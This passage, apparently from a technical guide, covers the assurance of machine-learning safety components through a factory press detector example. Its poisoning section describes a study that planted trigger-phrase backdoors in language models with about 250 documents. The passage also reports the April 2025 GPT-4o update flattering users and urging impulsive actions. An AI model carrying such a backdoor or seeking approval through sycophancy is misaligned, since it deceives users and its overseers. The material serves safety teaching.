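| Completeness (6) | Missing attributes, no feedback loop, privacy and compliance omissions, missing rare cases, selection bias, unsynchronised sensors | Nearly all the images show the day shift |
| Accuracy (5) | Wrong class, badly drawn boxes, wrong level of detail, insufficient guidance, bias-driven errors | A box covers a fitter's body but leaves out the hand reaching towards the press |
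| Consistency (7) | Disagreement between labellers, ambiguous instructions, ignorance of the purpose, poor hand-offs, limited review and logging, no shared standards, misalignment between types of sensor | One labeller marks a reflection in a window as a person and another does not |

Much of this list describes problems with working conditions and management, although the study classifies every item as an annotation error. The problems interviewees mentioned most included missing feedback loops, insufficient guidance and ambiguous instructions, and telling labellers to be more careful would do little to fix these.

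The interviewees described labellers who could not tell whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant, and a project whose list of categories came from the United States and had no entry for trams. An expert at a labelling company complained of clients whose instructions ran to 140 pages, and a machine-learning engineer reported labellers saying they could do better if they knew what the data was for. Interviewees also said that when a program had drawn the labels in advance, some people approved them without really checking.

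Errors also enter when one organisation passes work to another. A carmaker typically sets the requirements, a supplier develops the perception software, and another supplier labels the images. One researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that the requirements might never go directly to the suppliers, and that the instructions labellers received were incomplete or altered. Keeping the work in-house does not necessarily solve this, because in-house teams tend to explain the details in meetings and then forget them.

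The same thing could easily happen to the factory. The machine builder asks for a detector that finds anyone within reach of the arm, in any posture. The software supplier shortens this to "label all people". The labelling firm applies its usual rule of drawing a box only when more than half of a person is visible. The cleaner behind the pallet gets no box, even though every labeller has followed the instructions. If the detector later misses someone, the failure has to be reported back through all three firms before anybody changes the rule.

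The study is better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often they occur or how dangerous they are. Interviews cannot measure how much a mistake lowers a detector's performance, and the researchers list that as future work. They also dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, which could have excluded a rare but lethal one. Four industry experts who later reviewed the list raised poor automatic labels and human fatigue, neither of which has its own entry.

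One of the four compared the list to a catalogue of failure modes, and it would work well as one. ML FMEA, the failure analysis of the training pipeline, has eleven steps, but none is specifically for labelling. A team could add a labelling step, start from these 18 entries and score each for severity.

### Data cascades

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked in high-stakes fields such as health and conservation. The paper used the term "data cascades" for compounding events that start with a data problem and cause harm later. It reported a prevalence of 92% and described the cascades as invisible, delayed and often avoidable.

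A sample of 53 people cannot establish a rate for the whole industry, but later complaints from car suppliers about thin guidance and costly review are consistent with Sambasivan and colleagues' explanation, which blamed ordinary practices that undervalue data work. Responsibility is also scattered, and the people who save money on labelling seldom have to investigate a missed cleaner two years later. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* notes that data work can involve collectors, labellers and developers, as well as database, legal and licensing teams.

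*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), another interview study, extends the concern to newer sources of data: model-generated labels, synthetic data, and one model's judgments of another's output. A tired labeller misses some of the kneeling people, but a labelling program whose training data contained none may miss nearly all of them, and each miss then becomes a training example for the next detector.

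### Poisoned examples

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to make a component misbehave. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, such as one that takes effect only when someone in an image wears a particular patterned jacket. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find it, because nobody in the test images wears that jacket.

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, for instance 0.1%. A large language model trains on hundreds of billions of words or more, so that share would be an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the share matters. The team trained language models of four sizes from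 scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave larger models proportionally more clean text.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began normally, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally unless the trigger appeared, and then to produce gibberish. They varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes and repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total. To measure success, they gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared how random its output was.

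The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The success of a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of attacks during fine-tuning, when developers adjust a trained model with a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

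These results undermine the idea that a large amount of clean data dilutes a small amount of poison. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws in code or bypass safety measures. The largest model in the experiment was also much smaller than leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add afterwards. In one setting, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

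The experiment also covered only language models, so its figure of 250 cannot be applied directly to cameras. But it shows that a percentage can be misleading. A factory that gets 99.9% of its 400,000 images from trusted sources still has 400 from somewhere else, and it cannot assume the other 399,600 will cancel out their effect.

Anthropic argues that attackers already found it harder to get documents into a particular training set than to write enough of them. It also thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a set of examples.

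That advantage depends on inspection working, and recent experiments with language models give reasons to doubt that it does. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing unwanted examples from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed in small models that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean data. A team that approves each batch separately could therefore miss a problem that appears only when the batches are combined.

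In the factory, a poisoned image might show someone in the patterned jacket with the label "empty". Suppose a reviewer checks 400 of 40,000 images (1%) at random. If 250 images are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If only 50 are poisoned, the chance falls to about 40%.

Even then, the reviewer has to recognise that the image is poisoned. A missing box around a person looks exactly like an ordinary labelling mistake, and most reviewers would simply correct it and move on. Someone would probably become suspicious only after finding several such mistakes involving the same jacket and the same supplier.

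### Labelling rules and second opinions

The cheapest control is a written rule that settles difficult cases in advance. In the factory, labellers might be told to draw a box around any visible part of a person, however small, including outstretched hands. Pictures of people behind pallets or in winter coats would help them more than extra pages of text. The rule should also include the detector's purpose, since a labeller who knows that it stops a press has a reason to look twice at a grey shape near the arm.

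No labelling rule can cover every case because, as one testing expert told Saeeda and colleagues, nobody can write guidelines for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Labellers therefore need an "unsure" button and someone to answer their questions. Each answer can go into a new, numbered version of the rule, providing the feedback loop that many interviewees found missing.

A second control is to have several people label the same image and use the majority label. Suppose three labellers each mislabel an image with probability e, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three are, which has probability e³. The total is 3e² − 2e³. If each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of images.

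The factory can pay for fewer labels by having two people label each image and a third, the adjudicator, decide only when they disagree. The error rate stays at 2.8% if the adjudicator is as error-prone as the others, because a third vote can change the result only when the first two differ. At a 10% error rate, the first two differ on 18% of images, so the factory pays for an average of 2.18 labels per image instead of 3. An adjudicator who is wrong on only 2% of the disputed images would lower the total error rate to about 1.4%, though 2% may be optimistic because disputed images are usually the hard ones.

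All of this assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If the labelling firm's rule about half-visible people leads them all to the same wrong answer on 5% of the images, the vote will be wrong on those images and still have a 2.8% error rate on the other 95%. The total error rate is then 5% plus 2.8% of 95%, or about 7.7%.

| Arrangement | Wrong labels with a sound rule | Wrong labels with the faulty rule |
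|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 10% | 14.5% |
| Two labellers, adjudicator wrong on 2% of disputes | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5.8% |

With the faulty rule in place, going from three labellers to five removes about two percentage points of error, while correcting the rule removes almost five and costs far less. An adjudicator cannot help with images on which the rule misleads the labellers, because nobody disagrees about them. Other common causes can also lead labellers to make the same mistake. A blurred image is difficult for everyone, and if all three labellers start from the same automatic boxes, they may all overlook whatever the program missed. Each labeller should at least begin with an unmarked image.

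Cost limits how much of this checking a factory can do. One university researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that the volume of data makes manual review uneconomic. A sensible compromise would be to double-label every image that shows anything near the arm, and only a random sample of the rest.

### What agreement measures

Firms often judge labelling by how often two labellers agree, but the percentage can be misleading when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose two labellers each mark 50 out of 1,000 images as containing a person, and only 30 of these are the same images. They agree on those 30 and on the 930 that neither marked, or 96% of the total. But they disagree on 40 of the 70 images that at least one of them marked.

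Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement between two labellers for the agreement that chance would produce. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If both labellers marked 5% of the images at random, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² of them, or 90.5%. With an observed agreement of 96%, kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement.

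People confuse kappa with percentage agreement even in careful work. Saeeda and colleagues had two researchers classify the interview passages independently, and reported a kappa of 0.8 as "corresponding to 80% agreement". That would be true only if chance agreement were zero, so the two researchers probably agreed on more than 80% of the passages.

An accuracy target has the same weakness. One interviewee described labelling companies that aimed for 95%. If people appear in 5% of the factory's images, a labeller who marked every image as empty would reach that target. The contract should set a separate limit on how many people labellers can miss.

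Neither measure shows whether a factory's labels are right, since three labellers who follow the same bad rule will have a high kappa. The factory can check correctness by mixing in images whose answers it already knows. For example, a photographer could ask colleagues to kneel at marked spots around the press and note who was where. The labellers should not be able to tell these images from the others.

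### Provenance and access

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. For the image of the cleaner, it would list the camera, the time, the filter that selected the frame, the labeller, the versions of the labelling program and the rule, and anyone who changed the label later.

Such a record is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the factory finds that version 3 of the rule excluded half-visible people, it can have every image labelled under that version redone. If it suspects a labeller's account, it can check everything that account approved. It could also see from the record that the corrected jacket images all came from one supplier.

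Provenance does not establish whether a label is correct, because an image can have an accurate and complete history even if everyone mislabelled it. For a large purchased collection, even that history may be unavailable. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* cites audits that found licences hard to establish for data at the scale modern training needs.

Access limits make it harder for an attacker to get chosen examples into the training set, which Anthropic sees as the attacker's main difficulty. A labeller needs permission only to change labels on assigned images, not to add images or edit the log. Once a second person has approved a batch, the factory can freeze it and store a checksum, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. Before each run, the training engineer recalculates the checksum and compares it with the stored one. This prevents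 unnoticed changes after approval, but it doesn't detect poisoned images that were already in the batch.

Outside suppliers are harder to control. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that few studies have examined how practical this would be. A model bought ready-trained has learned from data that the factory never handled. Adelard still accepts that such a model may be reasonable where its better performance outweighs the risk, particularly in less hazardous uses. It asks for enough detail about the original training data and operating domain to show that they suit the new task. The buyer will have to secure that detail in the contract.

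### What runtime checks cannot repair

A factory might hope to catch the remaining data problems once the detector is running, and much of the research takes this approach. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI built into equipment such as vehicles and industrial machines. Eleven proposed ways to monitor data or predictions during operation. Only three dealt with protecting training data or model updates from corruption, only three examined label quality, and none covered the whole life cycle.

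The review explains why a monitor cannot make up for bad training data. Many monitors compare each new input with the training data and raise an alarm if it looks unfamiliar. If the training set contains kneeling cleaners labelled as empty floor, a new image of a kneeling cleaner looks familiar. The detector reports an empty zone, and the monitor raises no alarm because it relies on the same faulty data.

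One reviewed study shows how a fault can get into that baseline. In a simulation of equipment that monitors aircraft hydraulics, sensors gradually drifted out of adjustment while the shared model kept training on their readings. The proportion of real problems the model caught fell from 91.1% to 78.3%. Removing the influence of the bad readings recovered much of the loss, but that is possible only if someone can identify them.

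Gopinath and colleagues assemble the full argument from separate studies, and say that none of those studies followed a fault from collection to a missed alarm. They therefore cannot say how often this happens. The mechanism is still hard to dispute, because a comparison with bad data cannot reveal that the data is bad.

The remedy is to compare the detector with something developed independently of it. During operation, this can be a second sensor, such as the light barrier in the last metre before the arm. Before release, the factory can use independent reference data. The National Academies want the team that verifies a component to write its own data requirements, and a separate group to collect the images. An independent collection can reveal cases missing from the original images, which double labelling cannot do because it only rechecks those same images.

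In the factory, the second team would bring its own photographer, visit at night as well as by day, and place people at measured positions around the press. It could take the correct answers from those measurements without using the labelling firm or its rule. It would also keep its images from the training engineers, because a test set loses its value once people adjust the detector to suit it. If the detector missed the people kneeling behind pallets, the team could search the training set for similar scenes and find the missing boxes.

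The National Academies also suggest having several teams write requirements separately, and regard good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. As with labellers, the value of that agreement depends on how independent the teams are. For example, if two teams both ask the day-shift manager where people walk, both will probably leave out the cleaner.

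## Training, testing and the decision to release

Two developers who start from the same correctly labelled images can train detectors that behave quite differently, because each developer chooses what the training program optimises, how long it runs and which results to keep. Few of these choices appear in the specification, and most look like routine engineering.

### What developers decide

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the detector's outputs are from the labels. The developer chooses the formula for the loss. A formula that counts every image equally has the same weakness as accuracy, so the developer may need to make a missed person count for more. In the specification, one missed person may count as worse than 27 needless stops, but that ratio has no effect until somebody builds it into the loss or the threshold.

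Settings such as image size also matter. A single high-definition video frame contains over 6 million values (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025), so developers usually shrink images before training. Cutting the width from 1,920 pixels to 640, and the height in proportion, leaves a ninth as many pixels to process, but it also shrinks a hand that was 30 pixels wide to 10.

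Some faults are ordinary coding mistakes. For example, the training program might read colours in the order red, green, blue, while the controller supplies them as blue, green, red. The software doesn't crash, but orange safety jackets appear blue to the detector, and it works a little worse than it did in the laboratory.

Training usually starts from random weights, so developers often train several versions and keep the best. Suppose 20 versions would each miss 2% of people, and the developer tests them all on the same 500 images of people. Each should miss about 10. But if the versions make their mistakes independently, there is a 74% chance that at least one misses 5 or fewer. The developer would then keep that version and report a miss rate of 1% or better, but it would still miss 2% of people in new images.

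### A catalogue of real faults

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020) classifies the mistakes developers make when building neural networks. The paper counts something as a fault if the component's behaviour is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human mistake during development or training. By this definition, a component can be faulty even if its code contains no bug.

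The team analysed 477 discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 582 bug reports and code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub. At least two researchers examined each item to find the root cause of the fault. The team then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, and asked 21 others which of 15 fault categories they had encountered. Thirteen of the categories had each been encountered by at least half of those 21. The resulting taxonomy has five main classes.

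| Class | What goes wrong | Example in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong type of network, or a missing or badly configured layer | The network is too small to tell a crouching person from a sack |
| Tensors and inputs | Data in the wrong shape, type or format | The controller supplies colours in the wrong order |
| Training | Poor data, preprocessing, loss function, settings or testing | The developer stops training too early |
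| GPU usage | Misuse of the graphics processors that do the calculations | Parallel training processes share data incorrectly |
| API | Misuse of the functions in a software library | The developer forgets to switch the network out of training mode before testing it |

The interviews supplied 226 of the 375 faults, and the 1,059 written records supplied the other 149. Without the interviews, the taxonomy would have lacked 27 of its 92 most specific types. This is probably because developers report crashes, whereas a poorly chosen training set often causes only a mediocre score. A factory that relies on its bug tracker to learn how its detectors fail will therefore miss many faults.

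Ordinary programming faults are still the most common. When Humbatova and colleagues checked 100 random repair records from their GitHub projects, 97 were not specific to deep learning, so conventional code review remains worthwhile. The catalogue covers only faults that somebody noticed, and Stack Overflow discussions were included only if they had an accepted answer. Later studies, including Saeeda and colleagues' work on labelling errors, have addressed gaps in its coverage of data faults.

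### How testers can raise a score without improving the detector

Developers normally divide their images into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions and settings, and a test set for the final measurement. The tester chooses what goes into the test set, and that choice alone can change the measured miss rate tenfold. For example, the detector might miss 0.1% of standing people and 10% of kneeling people. Its overall miss rate would then be about 0.2% if 1% of the people in the test set were kneeling, and about 2.1% if 20% were. Standing people are easier to find and photograph, so a tester in a hurry will tend to produce the lower rate without meaning to. Reporting separate rates for standing and kneeling people avoids this problem.

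Reusing a test set makes its results unreliable more slowly. A developer sees that the detector missed somebody behind a red pallet, adds pictures of red pallets to the training set, and tests again. After twenty rounds the detector handles those test images very well, partly because the developer has fitted it to them by hand. The test set is now a second validation set, and the factory no longer has a final measurement of how well the detector works on new images.

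A tester can also move the threshold after seeing the scores. Suppose the lowest score among 1,000 images of people is 0.31. With the threshold at 0.30, the tester can report no misses in 1,000. Any detector could pass this way, although a poor one would then keep stopping the press when no one is there. The true miss rate is also not zero. If one more image arrives from the same source, each of the 1,001 images is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring lowest.

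### What a test without failures supports

Suppose the tester has done none of this, and the detector passes every test. If it fails on each demand with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

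The factory therefore needs 29,956 tests without a failure to support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the best figure ONR considers defensible for a computer-based safety system. If the detector fails once, the total needed rises to about 47,000. The 95% means that a detector worse than 1 in 10,000 would have at least a 95% chance of failing one or more of the 29,956 tests. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this detector is good enough.

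People enter the factory's zone about 200 times a week, so collecting 30,000 real entries would take almost three years. A camera that records 25 frames a second gets 100 frames of a person who crosses the zone in four seconds, so 300 crossings produce 30,000 images. These images amount to only about 300 tests, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a detector that misses a person in one will probably miss the same person in the next. Three hundred tests support a bound no tighter than 1%, and the images amount to even fewer tests if the same ten colleagues made all the crossings in the same overalls.

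The tests also have to resemble real demands, in roughly their real proportions. Thirty thousand crossings by day-shift volunteers are weak evidence of how the component will handle a cleaner crossing at 5.40 in the morning. Even with a realistic mix, the bound applies only to the average failure rate. If 300 of the 30,000 tests involve somebody kneeling, the bound for kneeling people is again 1%.

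Teams often undercount failures. A tester may discard a miss because the lens was dirty, although lenses also get dirty in use. The labels may also leave out the same half-hidden people that the detector misses, so the test records a failure as a pass. The detector must also stay the same throughout testing. If test 12,000 exposes a miss and the developers retrain the detector, the test count goes back to zero, as it does after a later update.

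Retraining and testing again can also produce a misleading pass. If ten retrained versions each have a failure rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, even if each faces 30,000 fresh tests. A team that reports only the successful run cannot claim 95% confidence, so it should record every attempt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Good test results can also outweigh a justified doubt. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's fuller account, describes a model that also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

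To train such an update, OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour, much as the loss shapes the factory detector's.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had judged each change beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably also increased sycophancy. OpenAI saw cases in which the model's memory of a user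 made the flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The problem seems to have come from a combination of changes, unlike the faults in the 2020 taxonomy, which are each traced to an identifiable mistake.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before launch generally looked good, as did the A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users, and no pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy specifically. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not made it an explicit part of hands-on testing. Some expert testers still said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its changed tone and style.

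OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

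OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to help train the model and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on a test of approval, so the good A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. The expert testers relied instead on their own sense of how the model ought to behave, but their doubts were not enough to stop the launch.

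OpenAI changed its approval process afterwards. It now has to approve the model's behaviour explicitly for each launch, and it committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block one. Proxy measurements or testers' impressions can be enough, even when the A/B results look good. The company also said that it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process;
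- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

These accounts are unusually frank, but they omit scores and the number of testers who objected, so an outsider cannot judge how strong the warning was. The new rule is still a sensible response to what OpenAI reports, because it lets evidence that nobody planned to collect affect the decision.

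### Keeping the test apart from the work

A separate test team is the most familiar control. The factory's second team, with its own photographer, did not build the detector and has no reason to prefer easy images. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) goes further by proposing that people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system assess it, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. These assessors would examine how people built the system as well as its results, during development instead of only after release. The proposed method includes a matrix of each stakeholder's responsibilities at each stage, and questions for checking whether the stakeholder fulfilled them.

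However, outsiders may lack access to the data and records they need. OpenAI is trying to combine outside judgment with inside access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The arrangements include procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They will be most useful if unwelcome findings can reach the public. Kim and colleagues' method has had only an early trial, on a document-tagging tool and a housing-assistance tool, plus interviews with six experts. It found problems specific to each system, but nobody yet knows whether using the method makes systems safer.

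The second team should also store its test images where no developer can open them, run the detector itself, and report only the results. Even a score leaks some information, since a developer who can submit a hundred versions will eventually find one that happens to do well on the hidden images. One submission per planned release is a reasonable limit. Developers need to see some failures to fix them, and once they have seen an image, the second team should move it to the training set and add a new one to the test set.

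Before the test, the factory should also write down what counts as a pass. The criteria might require 3,000 staged entries, at least 600 of them by people kneeling or crouching, with a stated threshold, no missed person and no more than 20 stops per 5,000 carts. They should define a miss and specify what happens if one occurs. A tester who wants to excuse the dirty lens then has to ask openly for an exception. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a miss support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, so these criteria suit a press that also has its light barrier.

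Fixed release criteria would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the metrics OpenAI was watching were good. An AI developer needs a way to handle objections that fit none of its criteria. It could let any tester record such an objection and require a named manager to answer it in writing before the release.

### The six stages of AMLAS

This evidence has to support a claim that the factory can safely use this detector on this press. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a University of York method for building that claim into a safety case during development. Paterson and colleagues divide the method into six stages.

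| Stage | What the team has to establish | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's role, its surroundings and the hazards it could contribute to | The detector, the press, the light barrier, and the arm moving with someone in reach |
| 2. Requirements | Testable requirements for the model that match the system's safety requirements | How soon the detector must recognise a person, in which postures and light |
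| 3. Data | Data for training, validation and testing that suits those requirements | Night images, kneeling people, a separate test collection |
| 4. Learning | A training process that can produce a model meeting the requirements | Records of the loss, the settings and the reason for keeping this version |
| 5. Verification | A model that meets the requirements on inputs absent from its training data | The second team's sealed test |
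| 6. Deployment | A component that still meets the system's requirements once installed | Trials with the real camera, controller and press |

In the second stage, engineers translate a requirement about people and machines into one about images. Suppose the zone begins three metres from the arm and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. The person reaches the arm in about 1.9 seconds. If the arm takes half a second to stop, the detector has about 1.4 seconds, or 13 images at ten per second, to recognise the person. A detector that usually succeeds by the twentieth image may be too slow here even if its accuracy score is excellent. If wear on the brake later doubles the stopping time, only eight images are left, and the old requirement is too lenient.

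The stages form a loop. If verification shows that the detector misses people with a bright window behind them, the team may have to tighten the requirements on lighting, collect more images and train again. AMLAS also provides argument patterns, templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. Each argument has a main claim and smaller claims that support it, which are linked to evidence, with the context and assumptions written beside them. The patterns save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that an argument copied into the wrong setting can be dangerous. For example, a claim about a detector above a well-lit press may not hold for the same detector above a loading bay.

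The method suits components like the factory's, which learn from labelled examples before release and then stay fixed. Its developers illustrate it with a road-sign detector and report uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace. That is good evidence that engineers can apply it, but showing that it leads to better release decisions would require a comparison with similar projects. A well-organised argument also doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. A team that claims 1 failure in 10,000 from test results still needs the 30,000 independent demands at stage 5.

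AMLAS is not mainly intended for large language models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continue. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new levels of capability bring complexity that nobody can fully foresee.

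### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Engineers including Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, have criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Whoever writes a safety case starts with the claim that the system is safe and then collects support for it. They might collect very different evidence if they started by asking how the press could kill a cleaner.

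In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

The criticism is sound, but it applies to more than safety cases. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o launch do not mention a safety case, and the company still gave more weight to the evidence that favoured release. Readers can at least see the assumptions in a written argument. If the factory's safety case includes the assumption that nobody enters the zone at night, the cleaner's supervisor can read it and object, whereas that assumption would be much harder to find in a folder of test scores.

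If the machine builder hires a consultant to write the safety case after signing the delivery contract, the conclusion is more or less settled. AMLAS reduces this risk by starting the case early, when a bad result can still change the design, but a team that has worked on an argument for a year will also have grown attached to it. The factory could assign a second engineer to argue that the detector is unsafe, using the hazards from the STPA, and put every unanswered objection in the case beside the favourable evidence, so that the manager who decides on release sees both.

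### Staged reviews and the power to say no

Releasing in stages gives that manager several chances to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use the model in their work) and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers both the model and the safeguards around it. If the evidence falls short, the company can halt training or withhold the release.

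Before employees use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as bypassing safety or security limits. It also replays records of past jobs done with Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Before a public release, it runs more evaluations and publishes the results, and for its most advanced models it uses an automated system that tries to break the safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, outside parties also test the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews alerts from internal use for signs that the underlying behaviour has changed.

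This arrangement helps because each review can use evidence that did not exist at the previous one. A factory could do the same on a small scale. It might first test the detector on recorded images, then run it above the working press for a month, logging its output but leaving it disconnected while the existing protection stays active. It could then connect the detector, with the arm running at reduced speed. At 200 entries a week, a month would yield only about 850 real demands, but these would include the night cleaner's entries.

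Reviews also need someone who can block a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The 2026 arrangements keep the group and the committee. The power to block a release therefore belongs to people who also answer for the company's commercial results, not to the specialists who advise them.

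The factory could let the safety manager, whose pay does not depend on output, hold back a detector. Only the plant director could overrule that decision, in writing and with reasons recorded in the safety case. This would make a refusal hard to dismiss. The director keeps the power to overrule because leaders need to weigh safety against other things, and a specialist with an absolute veto might block harmless changes.

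## Operation: automatic monitors and human supervisors

Once the detector controls the press, operators, shift leaders and cleaners influence it, as engineers do. Few of them will have read the safety case, and they can change what the press does without altering the detector's weights.

### How operators influence a running detector

One way is to use the detector outside its operating domain. Suppose it does well above the press, so the production manager mounts a copy above a packing robot, where the camera is lower and people wear hairnets. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, gives a similar example. A plant might take a vision system that watches for fire in an auxiliary building and reuse it in a room full of safety equipment,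 where it may perform differently. Adelard thinks AI's apparent intelligence encourages such reuse, because people who see it do a job that used to need a human may assume it understands the job as a human would.

Operators can also silence alarms. If the equipment around the press sounds 50 alarms a week and only one reveals a real problem, an operator who ignores them all is right 98% of the time and will probably mute the buzzer. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue among the ways human control fails. Fewer and better alarms would help, as would a mute button that resets after a few minutes.

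The same fault in an AI tool can lead one operator to trust it too little and another to trust it too much. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) describe a hypothetical air traffic control tool that recommends a landing order. If controllers repeatedly cannot understand its recommendations in time, they may start to ignore them, which the paper calls disuse, or follow them without understanding, which it calls misuse. The paper suggests watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept the AI's decisions. The press's controller could record how quickly each operator restarts the arm after a stop. An operator who always restarts it within two seconds is probably not checking the floor first.

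Operators' corrections influence the detector more slowly. Suppose the factory adds a "needless stop" button, and the engineer adds every image that operators mark with it to the training set, labelled "empty". The press stops for a cart, and a hurried operator presses the button without noticing the fitter bending down behind it. The next detector then trains on a picture of a person labelled "empty". Cases where the detector misses a person are seldom recorded, so the corrections as a whole push it towards stopping less often. It is safer to treat each correction as a suggestion and send the image to the labellers without the operator's answer.

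### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

Adelard describes three kinds of automatic monitor for an AI component. The table gives a version of each for the press.

| Monitor | What it reads | Factory version | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
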